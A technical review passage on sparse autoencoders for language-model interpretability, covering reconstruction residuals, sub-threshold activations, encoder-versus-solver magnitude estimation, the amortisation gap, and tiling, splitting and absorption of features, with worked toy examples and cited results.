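If weak activations collectively carry information, that information should be in the residual, the difference between an activation vector and its reconstruction. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) studied the residuals of published TopK and JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear map from the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ to the residual on 150,000 activation vectors and tested it on another 97,000.

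The linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the residual's variance, depending on the SAE. Some linear predictability makes sense, because a feature the SAE has never learned always ends up in the residual, and a linear map can predict it from $\mathbf{x}$. The map did more than undo shrinkage. Predictions that only undid shrinkage would point almost exactly along $\mathbf{x}$, but the map's predictions had a cosine with $\mathbf{x}$ of only about 0.5.

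The linear part shrank as SAEs grew, while the rest hardly changed. For SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with an L0 of about 60, Engels and colleagues fitted the fraction of variance unexplained as

$$0.186+2.708\,W^{-0.317},$$

where $W$ is the number of latents. This gives about 31% for an SAE with 16,384 latents and 22% for one with a million. However large the SAE, 18.6% would remain. The nonlinear part, which neither the reconstruction nor the linear map explains, stayed at about 12.2% of the variance at every size. The extrapolation to larger SAEs is only a guess, and at some other layers the nonlinear part did fall slightly as SAEs grew. It also fell when L0 rose, so allowing more latents per input recovers some of what is missing.

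The residual affects the model's predictions. Engels and colleagues replaced activations in Gemma 2 9B with the reconstruction plus either the linear or the nonlinear part of the residual. Adding back each part reduced the damage to next-token predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size. If the model were insensitive to changes of this size around the original activation, the reconstruction would have done almost no damage. The model therefore can't be suppressing the whole residual, though it might still suppress the part that comes from weak readings.

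Activity below the threshold contributes to both the linear and the nonlinear error. Suppose a latent has a threshold of 1 and there is no interference. If its feature's intensity is always below 1, the latent never activates, and a linear map can predict the error perfectly. If the feature is rare and its intensity is evenly spread between 0 and 2, the error equals the intensity when the intensity is below 1 and is zero when it is above 1. The best linear map then explains only about 12% of the error's variance.

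Engels and colleagues propose a model with three sources of error: features the SAE hasn't learned, a dense component that no sparse sum can represent, and error the SAE introduces for the features it has learned. The introduced error includes weak readings that a latent's threshold removes, wrong directions, and wrong magnitudes. The variation spread over 400 directions in the reasoning example could count as dense. They tested their method for separating the sources by using SAE reconstructions as artificial data and adding known amounts of noise. The estimates of dense and introduced error correlated with the corresponding noise at 0.98 and 0.90. But the method failed on data made from random vectors, and it can't split the introduced error into these parts.

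Training an SAE on a narrower kind of text reduces the number of features it has to learn. O'Neill and colleagues repeated the analysis with their medical SAEs for Gemma-2-9b. These left a smaller residual than SAEs trained on general text, and less of it was linear. This suggests that much of the linear part consists of missing features rather than weak readings of features that already have latents.

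### SAE errors compared with random errors

*SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, published by Wes Gurnee in March 2024, seemed to show that SAEs discard something especially important. Gurnee replaced residual stream activations in GPT-2-small with either their SAE reconstructions or random points equally far from the originals. The reconstructions changed the next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, measured by KL divergence. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio was between 0.9 and 1.7. Shrinkage didn't explain the gap. Errors building up over many tokens didn't explain it either, because replacing a single token's activation gave a similar result.

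A reader's comment under the post attributes the gap to noise suppression. A random error is almost perpendicular to every direction that later layers read, so each reading changes only slightly and may stay below the cutoff. An SAE's error may be concentrated on a few features, which pushes their readings past the cutoff. On this view, SAEs do worse than random noise because they have learned roughly the right directions. Another reader suggested that an SAE might leave out some features, which would also concentrate the error.

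Much of the gap came from using uniformly random errors as the baseline. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and a uniformly random error is mostly in directions where they hardly vary. Lee and Heimersheim repeated the experiment with random errors that match the covariance of real activations. At layer 6, these errors changed the output about as much as SAE errors did. Their effect was generally closer to that of SAE errors than the effect of uniform errors was, but the results varied considerably between layers.

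SAE errors are roughly as harmful as realistic errors of the same size, at least in the middle of GPT-2-small. This removes a reason to think that SAEs lose unusually important information. But realistic errors of that size also change the model's predictions, so the lost information still matters.

Lee and Heimersheim also scaled SAE error vectors from zero to well beyond their normal length. As the length increased, the model's output typically changed little at first and then more steadily. A small enough part of the error could therefore be harmless on its own even if the whole error is not. However, they scaled all the sources of error together, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of any one source.

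### Isolating the weak activity

To find out whether weak readings matter, we would have to change them and leave the missing features, wrong directions and wrong magnitudes alone. Choose a latent whose feature is easy to check, such as the one for Arabic script, and find Arabic tokens on which its pre-activation $z_i$ is positive but below its threshold. There are then two interventions to try:

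$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}\;\rightarrow\;\hat{\mathbf{x}}+z_i\mathbf{d}_i\qquad\text{or}\qquad\mathbf{x}\;\rightarrow\;\mathbf{x}-z_i\mathbf{d}_i$$

Two tests could show whether a feature's activity below the threshold matters to the model. The first adds the feature's below-threshold component back to the SAE's reconstruction, and the second removes it from the original activation. In each test, we would compare the change in the language model's loss with the change caused by a control vector of the same length.

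The correction to Gurnee's result shows that the choice of control matters. A uniformly random vector is a poor control because it would make almost any real direction look important. The control for the restoration could be the difference between two unrelated activations, scaled to the same length. Deleting part of an activation tends to do more damage than adding something to it, so the control for the deletion should remove something already present, such as an equal length of an active latent's contribution.

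The interventions should also cover many latents at once. In the example with 400 weak features, deleting one lowers the neuron's reading only from 2 to 1.995, while deleting all of them lowers it to zero. An experiment on single latents would therefore seem to support suppression even if the joint-information hypothesis were true.

Adding back every weak reading would not work, because the directions overlap. With 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the positive readings at full size would add up to about 3.6 times the activation vector. Encoder biases lower this figure in a trained SAE, but the sum would still count the same content several times. It would be better to hold the active latents' magnitudes fixed and solve for the weak ones jointly, so that they reconstruct only what the active latents leave unexplained.

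An experiment in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) is designed much like the deletion test. It sets chosen latents to zero, decodes the rest, and adds back the SAE's original error so that nothing else changes. Zeroing nine latents of a TopK SAE cut the model's accuracy on a task from 100% to 18.4%, while zeroing nine other latents with similar frequency and strength left it at 93.6% on average. However, these latents were active, and the procedure adds back any reading below the cutoff as part of the original error. A test of weak readings would have to subtract them from the error first.

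*Beyond a Bag of Features* could supply test cases. It tracks latents that stop activating when added adjectives make a prompt more specific, which happens more often in later layers than in earlier ones. Some of these latents may still have a weak positive pre-activation just below the threshold. Restoring those values might show whether the model still uses the feature or has replaced it with a more specific one.

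No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have restored or deleted only the activity below the threshold. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) estimated each latent's influence from gradients, which measure how the output responds to a very small change in the latent. It found that activation size did not reliably indicate influence, and that at most a few of the weakly active latents seemed to have any influence. This mildly supports suppression, but on a plateau such small changes would have little effect whatever the latent encodes.

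The closest pruning experiment is in Riggs and Brinkmann's older post on the square-root penalty. They removed the lowest-activating latents from their SAEs and asked whether these latents matter for the model's predictions or only fit noise. Together, the pruning and the new penalty gave a lower squared error with fewer active latents per input. This suggests that the weakest latents improve reconstruction too little to justify the extra active latents, but a latent that adds little to reconstruction can still affect the next token. The removed latents had also passed the encoder's cutoff, so the experiment did not test activity below it.

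## Linear encoders compared with solving for magnitudes input by input

Even above the threshold, a latent's magnitude can be wrong, because all the encoders described so far compute it from one projection of the input without accounting for which other latents are active. Gated, TopK and JumpReLU encoders free that projection from the L1 penalty, but not from interference by other active latents.

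Suppose two feature directions of length one have a cosine of 0.5 and both features are present at intensity 1, so that $\mathbf{x}=\mathbf{d}_1+\mathbf{d}_2$. The projection onto $\mathbf{d}_1$ is $1+0.5=1.5$, and so is the projection onto $\mathbf{d}_2$. If the latents output these readings, the reconstruction is 50% too long. We can instead look for two magnitudes that together explain both readings:

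$$a_1+0.5\,a_2=1.5,\qquad 0.5\,a_1+a_2=1.5$$

The only solution is 1 and 1.

A linear encoder could also get this case right, because its rows don't have to match the decoder directions. The row $\tfrac43(\mathbf{d}_1-0.5\,\mathbf{d}_2)$ gives 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second. But a row in $n$ dimensions has only $n$ numbers to adjust, so it can't cancel the interference from thousands of other features. In the Gemma-sized example with 50 active features, this interference typically moves a raw reading by about 0.15. Given the right 50 latents, solving for their magnitudes together would remove that error.

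### Solvers that keep the dictionary fixed

An SAE's decoder directions make up its dictionary. Finding exactly the best few latents for an input takes too long when the dictionary is large, so researchers use approximate methods.

Matching pursuit chooses latents one at a time. It projects the input onto every direction, picks the latent with the largest reading, and uses that reading as the latent's magnitude. It then subtracts the latent's contribution and repeats the process on the remainder. In the example, the readings tie at 1.5. If the first latent is picked first, its magnitude is 1.5 and the remainder is $\mathbf{d}_2-0.5\,\mathbf{d}_1$, which gives the second latent a magnitude of 0.75. The squared error is 0.19, compared with 0.75 for the raw projections, but the two features are equally intense and their magnitudes should be equal. Making the second feature 1% more intense would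 reverse the order and halve the first latent's magnitude. Orthogonal matching pursuit avoids this by re-solving for all the chosen magnitudes after each pick, and would return 1 for both latents.

FISTA (the Fast Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm) adjusts all the magnitudes at once. It minimises

$$\tfrac12\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_i a_i,$$

which is the L1 problem again, except that halving the squared error makes a lone latent lose $\lambda$ instead of $\lambda/2$. Apart from a momentum term that speeds it up, each step is

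$$a_i\;\leftarrow\;\max\big(0,\;a_i+\eta\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}})-\eta\lambda\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. A latent's magnitude rises if the reconstruction has too little along its direction and falls if it has too much. With intensities of 2 and 1, no penalty and $\eta=2/3$, the magnitudes go from zero to 1.67 and 1.33, then to 1.78 and 1.22, and approach 2 and 1.

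The penalty in FISTA reintroduces shrinkage. With $\lambda=0.1$, the two features of intensity 1 are recovered at 0.93. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) removes the shrinkage by keeping the latents that FISTA selected and re-solving for their magnitudes without the penalty, much as the refinement test does. This recovers both features at 1, but it can't restore a feature that the penalty has already set to zero. Matching pursuit has no penalty, so it doesn't produce this kind of shrinkage.

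To separate the quality of a dictionary from that of its encoder, Rajamanoharan and colleagues' gated SAE paper replaced the encoders of trained SAEs with a solver and kept the decoders. The solver was gradient pursuit, an approximate form of orthogonal matching pursuit. The encoder fell short of the solver by much less in the gated SAE than in the ordinary one, and correcting the ordinary SAE's shrinkage didn't fully remove this difference.

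They also found that when the solver could use only 10 latents per input, dictionaries from SAEs trained with an L0 of about 100 did better than those from SAEs trained with an L0 of about 10. This fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's later finding that training with too low an L0 distorts the directions an SAE learns. The result may also be partly an artefact of the barely active latents that inflate an ordinary SAE's L0.

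### The amortisation gap

An encoder applies the same learned computation to every input, which statisticians call amortised inference. The amortisation gap is the accuracy lost by doing this instead of solving for each input separately. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill et al., November 2024) proves that the gap can't be zero for an encoder made of a linear map and a ReLU.

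The theorem assumes $N$ features in $M$ dimensions, where $M$ is smaller than $N$. At most $K$ features are present at once, where $K$ is at least 2, and any combination of up to $K$ can occur. The features' directions must also differ enough that an ideal solver can recover every combination exactly.

The proof uses inputs with one or two features present. Let $w_{ij}$ be latent $j$'s reading when only feature $i$ is present, at intensity 1. Each latent's reading of its own feature must be correct, so $w_{jj}=1$. A negative $w_{ij}$ causes no error when feature $i$ is alone, because the ReLU sets it to zero. But when features $i$ and $j$ are both present at intensity 1, latent $j$'s reading is $1+w_{ij}$, which is correct only if $w_{ij}=0$. Every encoder row would therefore have to be perpendicular to all the features except its own, which requires $N$ independent directions in a space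 that has only $M$. The argument about pairs also applies to JumpReLU and TopK encoders, because they leave the surviving readings unchanged.

The theorem doesn't quantify the gap, and it requires exact recovery of every combination, however rare. O'Neill and colleagues note that earlier proofs in favour of simple encoders require less, such as finding the right support with high probability on typical random inputs. An encoder can find the right support and still get the magnitudes wrong.

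One experiment tested how much the gap matters, using synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions and three features present at a time. Each method's score was the correlation between a latent's output and the true intensity of its matching feature, averaged over features.

- When they trained encoders directly on the true intensities, the best encoder with a hidden layer scored about 0.1 higher than the linear one. With 1,000 features in 200 dimensions and 20 present, the advantage was slightly larger.
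- When they supplied the true dictionary, an SAE whose magnitudes a solver had improved scored highest.
- When each method had to learn both the dictionary and the magnitudes, sparse coding, which solves for every input, scored more than 10% higher than the SAE.

The experiment with true intensities is the clearest evidence against the linear encoder, because the encoder was trained on those intensities and still did worse. Sparse coding's lead is harder to interpret. The intensities came from a normal distribution, so half were negative. A ReLU can't output negative values, but sparse coding as O'Neill and colleagues define it can, which may explain some of the difference. O'Neill and colleagues also didn't include TopK or JumpReLU SAEs in these comparisons.

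### Encoders against FISTA on planted intensities

Choi and colleagues ran a larger test in October 2026, with non-negative intensities and a TopK SAE. They planted between 3,072 and 12,288 random feature directions in 768 dimensions, with an average of 60 features present in each input. Intensities averaged about 1 and mostly fell between 0.6 and 1.6. In some versions of the data all features were equally common, and in others a few were far more common than the rest. There were 16 settings in total. They trained each SAE for five passes over a million inputs and repeated the training with three random seeds.

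They then froze the trained dictionaries and replaced the encoder's outputs with the result of 50 FISTA steps. The table gives results for equally common features. "Direction match" is the average cosine similarity between matched learned and true directions, and $R^2$ is 1 for a perfect reconstruction.

| Encoder | Features | Direction match | Correlation with true intensity: encoder | With FISTA | $R^2$: encoder | With FISTA |
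|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.833 | 0.975 | 0.659 | 0.885 |
| ReLU | 6,144 | 0.970 | 0.780 | 0.962 | 0.633 | 0.872 |
| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.157 | 0.168 | 0.268 | 0.249 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.982 | 0.862 | 0.947 | 0.812 | 0.920 |
| TopK | 6,144 | 0.810 | 0.611 | 0.669 | 0.646 | 0.699 |
| TopK | 12,288 | 0.181 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.400 | 0.423 |

With 3,072 features, both SAEs learned almost perfect directions, but their encoders left a lot of error that better magnitudes could remove. The TopK result matters most because TopK has no sparsity penalty, so its improvement can't come from undoing shrinkage. With 12,288 features, the directions were poor and better magnitudes hardly helped.

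The correlations are weaker evidence about magnitudes than they appear. They are calculated over all inputs, including those where the feature is absent, and the intensities vary little when it is present. A latent that output 1 whenever its feature was present, and 0 otherwise, would have a correlation of about 0.97 in the setting with 3,072 features. A high correlation therefore depends mostly on keeping the latent at or near zero when its feature is absent. The rise in $R^2$ is better evidence, since wrong magnitudes lower it directly. But FISTA also chose which latents were active, so neither measure isolates the magnitudes as the refinement test does.

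A solver can't make up for a bad dictionary, so Choi and colleagues also used one during training. Their method, ConSDL, runs FISTA on each input and refits the magnitudes before updating the dictionary. An extra term in the loss penalizes similar directions among latents that are active together. ConSDL recovered the directions and intensities almost perfectly in all 16 settings. These settings suit the method, however, because every input is a sparse sum of fixed directions and features appear independently of one another.

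Refitting also reduced the number of dead latents. On the language model Pythia-160M, a version with neither refitting nor the extra term reached an $R^2$ of 0.69, and 9,767 of its 12,288 latents were dead. Adding refitting raised $R^2$ to 0.92 and left no dead latents at a similar L0. The version without refitting needed twice the penalty to become that sparse, so shrinkage during training may damage the dictionary as well as the outputs.

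### Matching pursuit as an encoder

In June 2025, Costa, Fel and colleagues, in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, built MP-SAE, an SAE based on matching pursuit. It has no separate encoder weights, and *SynthSAEBench* describes it as a TopK SAE that selects its latents in series rather than in parallel. According to *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026), its advantage is that each step of matching pursuit can only reduce the error, whereas TopK can select two competing latents that together overshoot the input. In the example with a cosine of 0.5, adding the second raw projection to the first leaves the squared error unchanged at 0.75.

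The greedy magnitudes are correct if the selected directions are perpendicular. A companion paper, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), argues that in hierarchies of concepts, a general concept is roughly perpendicular to its special cases, while the special cases resemble one another. On synthetic data with 20 such concepts, MP-SAE recovered the relations between the directions when the special cases were not too similar. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs merged special cases with their general concept. On four image models, the directions in MP-SAE dictionaries were more similar overall than those in standard SAE dictionaries, but the latents active on any one input were less similar. This should reduce the error from picking latents one at a time.

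When directions overlap, an MP-SAE magnitude also depends on when the latent was picked. Costa and colleagues trained MP-SAEs on images of handwritten digits and found that latents with large average magnitudes tended to be picked early. These latents resembled whole digits, and later picks added pen strokes, which they interpreted as a hierarchy from coarse to fine. A small magnitude may therefore indicate either a weak feature or one that earlier picks had already partly covered.

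Choi and colleagues' comparison of training runs on CLIP suggests the same conclusion. They matched latents between SAEs trained with different random seeds. The matched directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 for ConSDL, 0.69 for MP-SAE and 0.56 for TopK. The matched outputs correlated at 0.74 for ConSDL, 0.50 for TopK and only 0.28 for MP-SAE. MP-SAE's low output correlation could arise because its magnitudes depend on the order in which it selects latents, and slightly different dictionaries can reverse that order, but the comparison doesn't test this explanation.

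Solvers are also slower than linear encoders. On Pythia-160M with 12,288 latents, encoding one token took about 0.4 microseconds with TopK, 8 with ConSDL and 31 with MP-SAE.

### Whether a model could use these magnitudes

One argument for preferring the cruder linear encoder comes from Bricken and colleagues, who, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues summarise it, thought it implausible that a network could use features that only an iterative algorithm can recover. A linear encoder finds only features whose presence a simple linear map can predict, and the network itself applies simple linear maps to its activations. In the opening example, a neuron in the next layer with weights along $\mathbf{d}_1$ receives 1.5. If intensity means what that neuron receives, the solver's answer of 1 is wrong. Rajamanoharan and colleagues left open whether the linear encoder is preferable.

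O'Neill and colleagues reply that a single linear step is too restrictive for an encoder, because a layer's activations result from many rounds of attention and MLP computation. They trained three kinds of encoder on layer 9 of GPT-2-small and had GPT-4o describe 500 latents from each, then predict from each description where the latent would be active. The median prediction score was 0.83 for an encoder with a hidden layer and about 0.6 for both the linear encoder and an iterative solver. They say this refutes the idea that interpretable latents require simple encoders. The result is evidence against that idea, but a latent that is easy to describe may still play no part in the model's computation, and their solver, which they had not optimised, did no better than the linear encoder.

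The two sides are partly answering different questions. The joint solution is better for describing what an activation vector contains, since it returns 1 and 1 in the example. *From Flat to Hierarchical* takes this view and argues that useful features need not be readable by a linear map. A linear reading is appropriate for finding what the next layer receives, but an SAE's encoder may not give the right one, since its training doesn't involve the later layers. In the example, the row that cancels interference reads 1 and the row along $\mathbf{d}_1$ reads 1.5. Both readings are linear, and only the later layer's weights determine which, if either, matches what the model uses.

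## Several latents covering one range of intensities

The comparison of encoders was based on the assumption that each feature has one latent. An SAE can also divide a feature's range of intensities among several latents, so that one is active when the feature is weak, another when it is moderate and a third when it is strong. Researchers call this tiling. The output of a single latent then gives little information about the feature's intensity, which is mostly encoded by which latent is active.

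### Why a straight ray gives no reason to tile

Suppose the activation vector moves along a ray from the origin as intensity rises. One latent pointing along the ray reconstructs every intensity with an L0 of 1. Using a second latent for the upper half of the range would not change the error, the L0 or the L1 penalty.

The usual encoders can't neatly divide a ray of intensities among several latents. Along a ray, a latent's pre-activation changes at a constant rate, so it crosses the threshold at most once. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent can switch on at some intensity and stay on, but it can't be active only in the middle of the range. In a TopK encoder without biases, doubling the intensity of a lone feature doubles every pre-activation and leaves their ranking unchanged.

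### Offset and curved paths

Tiling can help if the path bends or doesn't pass through the origin. Suppose every text about temperature adds the vector $(2,t)$ to the activations, where $t$ runs from 0 for cold to 2 for hot. Other texts add nothing, so the decoder's bias, which is the same for every text, can't supply the constant 2.

Suppose half of these texts are cold, at $(2,0)$, and half are hot, at $(2,2)$. With one latent, the best direction lies between the two points and leaves an average squared error of 0.76. (A small budget mixes correlated features in the same way.) Two latents, one in the direction of each point, eliminate the error, and each text still activates only one.

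Two latents that each follow one coordinate would also reconstruct both points exactly, but at a higher cost:

| Pair of latents | Outputs on cold text | Outputs on hot text | Average L0 | Average sum of magnitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per coordinate | 2 and 0 | 2 and 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Tiled | 2 and 0 | 0 and 2.83 | 1 | 2.41 |

An L0 penalty favours the tiled pair by $0.5\lambda$ per text and an L1 penalty by $0.59\lambda$. TopK favours it only when this feature can use just one latent, because both pairs reconstruct the feature exactly when it can use two.

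For a lukewarm text at $(2,1)$, both pairs need two active latents, so the L0 penalty is the same for each. The L1 penalty is still lower for tiling, because the tiled outputs are 1 and 1.41, which sum to 2.41, while the others are 2 and 1, which sum to 3. With unit-length directions, the magnitudes in an exact reconstruction can never sum to less than the length of the vector, and they equal it only if every active latent points in the vector's direction. An SAE can therefore lower its L1 penalty by having a latent that points at each place on the path.

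The rewards get smaller as the tiles get finer. For latents spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, with ideal magnitudes, the averages are:

| Latents on the circle | Sum of magnitudes, exact reconstruction | Squared error with one active latent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.273 | 0.182 |
| 8 | 1.055 | 0.050 |
| 24 | 1.006 | 0.006 |

### Variation in intensity discourages tiling

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained L1-penalised ReLU SAEs on points from such a circle, which is an example of a feature manifold (a feature whose values lie on a curve or surface instead of a ray). As they added latents, each one covered a narrower arc, and the loss kept falling slightly until dozens of latents covered the circle. For the surfaces of higher-dimensional spheres, it could take at least 10,000 latents before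 the loss levelled off.

They were worried that an SAE might spend its latents on ever finer tiles of a common feature and never learn the rare ones. In their model, the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and giving a feature $n$ latents reduces its loss to $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features learned grows in proportion to the number of latents, $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

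$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

For $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.05$, an SAE with ten times as many latents would find only about five times as many features. In one simulation, a single curved feature took up so many latents that an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

The result changed when the points' distance from the origin also varied, between 0.5 and 2. This distance is the feature's intensity, and the position around the circle is its value. The loss then levelled off at about $2d$ latents for a feature in $d$ dimensions, enough for one latent in each direction along each axis. Michaud and colleagues consider this the more realistic case and the best argument against runaway tiling.

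The encoder's bias probably explains the plateau, though they don't derive it. To be active only on a 45° arc of a circle of radius 1, a ReLU latent must subtract 0.92 from its reading and multiply the remainder by 13. This gives the correct output of 1 at the centre of the arc. In the same direction, the latent outputs 14 at radius 2 and nothing at radius 0.9. Latents along the axes need no bias, so their outputs scale correctly with the radius.

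JumpReLU SAEs levelled off at the same point, but this was hardly an independent test, because the penalty Michaud and colleagues used, $\tanh(0.1a)$, is nearly linear for magnitudes up to 2 and so acted much like their L1 penalty of $0.1a$. They didn't test TopK. Without biases, TopK chooses latents by angle regardless of radius, so variation in intensity might not make tiling less likely.

It is still unknown whether real SAEs are in the harmful regime. Michaud and colleagues suggest an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7, based on how quickly the frequencies of Gemma Scope latents fall with rank. But they measured slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, which would make $\alpha$ negative by their formula, so this estimate is weak evidence.

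### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed case of tiling in a production model. It examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to break a line of text, which requires the model to track how many characters the current line contains. Gurnee and colleagues used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once, with 10 million latents. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged each latent's output at each character count.

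The activations of ten latents rose and fell smoothly as the character count increased. One latent was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Latents for higher counts covered wider ranges. For most counts, two latents were active at once.

The count isn't an intensity along one direction, although this pattern looks like one divided into ranges. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activation vectors at each of 150 counts and found that the averages form a twisting curve, with 95% of their variance in six dimensions. Together, the ten latents reproduced the curve closely, with slight kinks near each latent's direction. Replacing the part of the activations in those six dimensions with the average for a different count changed whether the model predicted a line break, so the model uses this curve.

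A linear probe, which reads the count from a single direction, still achieved an $R^2$ of 0.985. A good linear fit is therefore poor evidence that a quantity lies on a ray. Gurnee and colleagues explain that keeping 150 counts distinguishable on a ray would require either enormous vectors for the high counts or very small gaps between neighbours. A curve can keep the points apart with vectors of similar length.

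On their account, position along the curve represents the count, and the vector's length represents the model's confidence in it. A low output from one of the ten latents could therefore mean either that the count is near the edge of that latent's range or that the model's confidence is low.

Dictionaries of different sizes learned latents with very similar ranges. This is evidence against runaway tiling, in which larger dictionaries keep cutting the curve into finer pieces, though only for one quantity.

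### Other tiled quantities

Earlier, *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs* found that about 50 of the 24,000 latents in an SAE for GPT-2 each respond to a limited range of token positions. *Chasing the counting manifold in open LLMs* repeated the line-breaking study on openly available models and also found latents with hill-shaped responses to position. Automatically generated labels often missed what these latents do in counting.

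Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and asked how many latents each SAE needed to capture quantities such as years, temperatures and days of the week. The explained variance kept rising as they counted more latents, well past the number of dimensions the curve for each quantity occupies. A handful of latents would have been enough if the SAE had learned a set of axes for the curve. They call this dilution, a mixture of tiles and shared axes with much redundancy.

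The tiles needn't be consecutive ranges. Most of the SAEs represented years with some latents that respond to the last digit, and so become active every ten years, and others that encode the decade. In plots for the days of the week, TopK latents divided the space by angle and L1 latents divided it along straight boundaries, as we would expect from their encoders.

These values all lie on curved paths. None shows an SAE dividing the intensity of a feature on a straight ray among several latents, which agrees with the argument that an SAE would gain nothing by doing so. A single latent can also carry a graded quantity. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* trained SAEs on a toy transformer that stores the order of two items in the relative strengths of their features, and found latents whose values, not just whether they are active, correspond to different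 orderings.

### Splitting and absorption

Several latents can share a feature for reasons other than tiling. In feature splitting, an SAE replaces a general latent with more specific ones. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for an uppercase "L". These latents divide the feature by meaning, and each can still cover the full range of intensities for its own kind of token. Gurnee and colleagues also found splitting within a tiled range. Three latents all covered roughly 20 to 45 characters, but one was active for every line width, one was more active on long lines, and one was more active when the count was near the line's limit.

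Absorption distorts magnitudes more. A general latent seems to work but outputs zero on certain inputs because a more specific latent represents the general feature there. Chanin and colleagues found a latent in a Gemma Scope SAE that is active on most tokens starting with "s" but outputs zero on "short". A latent for the word "short" is active instead, and its decoder direction includes a small component of "starts with S".

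Zeroing the "short" latent damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than zeroing any other latent. After Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from it, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect. So the model was using the "starts with S" feature even though the latent that seemed to measure it was zero.

Their proof shows why the L1 penalty encourages this. Take two perpendicular features, where $\mathbf{w}_2$ ("short") never appears without $\mathbf{w}_1$ ("starts with S"). Let the general latent's encoder row be $\mathbf{w}_1-\delta\mathbf{w}_2$ and the specific latent's decoder direction be $\mathbf{w}_2+\delta\mathbf{w}_1$. If both features are present at intensity 1, the general latent outputs $1-\delta$, the specific one outputs 1, and the reconstruction is

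$$(1-\delta)\mathbf{w}_1+(\mathbf{w}_2+\delta\mathbf{w}_1)=\mathbf{w}_1+\mathbf{w}_2.$$

The reconstruction is perfect for any $\delta$ from 0 to 1, but the outputs sum to $2-\delta$, so the L1 penalty pushes $\delta$ towards 1. Rescaling the specific latent's direction to length one raises its output to $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, but the sum still falls from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1. An L0 penalty stays constant until $\delta$ reaches 1, when the general latent switches off and the penalty drops by $\lambda$.

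At full absorption, the activation is 0 for the general latent and 1.41 for the specific one, although both features have an intensity of 1. The refinement test and the reconstruction bias γ would not reveal this error, because the reconstruction is already exact.

Absorption can also be partial. In a toy SAE experiment where the general feature varied in intensity, the general feature's latent had an output of 1 when the feature appeared alone at intensity 1. When the specific feature was also present, general intensities of 1, 0.9 and 0.75 gave outputs of 0.22, 0.12 and 0. A strong instance of the general feature that appears with the specific one could easily produce a lower output than a weak instance that appears alone.

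Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, since it counts only cases where the general latent does not activate at all and a single other latent clearly replaces it.

The tiled pair in the temperature example has the same form as full absorption. The "cold" latent doesn't activate on hot texts because the "hot" latent's direction includes the fixed part that all temperature texts share. If later layers use that fixed part as a separate feature meaning "about temperature", the "cold" latent's zero activation is a false zero. If they use only the position between cold and hot, the zero is a harmless result of the tiling. We can't tell which is true from the SAE's weights.

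### Finding a tiled group

Neighbouring tiles should have similar decoder directions. With eight latents around a circle, neighbours have a cosine of 0.71, and with 24 the cosine is 0.97. Michaud and colleagues looked for such neighbours in Gemma Scope SAEs and found few. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine above 0.97, but in the one they examined closely, the nearest neighbour of each was dead. This makes very fine tiling unlikely there but is little evidence about coarse tiling. Full absorption also produces a cosine of 0.71 between the general latent and the specific one, so similarity alone can't distinguish tiling from absorption.

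Patterns of joint activity help more, because distant tiles should almost never be active together, while neighbours should overlap at the edges of their ranges. Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of grouping latents for colours, days and temperatures. The clearest groups came from measuring how often one latent is active when another is, and from an Ising model, which estimates whether activity in one latent makes activity in another more or less likely, after allowing for how active each one is generally. Decoder similarity and the correlation between magnitudes did not separate the groups. The test used only nine latents, three for each quantity.

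When researchers can guess the quantity, the most direct check is to plot each latent's average output against it. With tiling, the curves peak at successive values of the quantity. With splitting, the latents cover the same range under different conditions. With absorption, a general latent has gaps that coincide with some other property. For a ReLU or JumpReLU latent, a peak in the middle of the range also shows that the path isn't straight, because the latent's output can't rise and then fall along a straight path.

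### Reading one intensity from several latents

Adding up the outputs of a group gives the wrong answer unless all its latents point the same way. In the temperature example, the tiled outputs sum to 2, 2.41 and 2.83 when $t$ is 0, 1 and 2. It works better to decode the group first. For the lukewarm text, the outputs of 1 and 1.41 decode to

$$1\cdot(1,\,0)+1.41\cdot(0.71,\,0.71)=(2,\,1),$$

and the second coordinate gives $t=1$.

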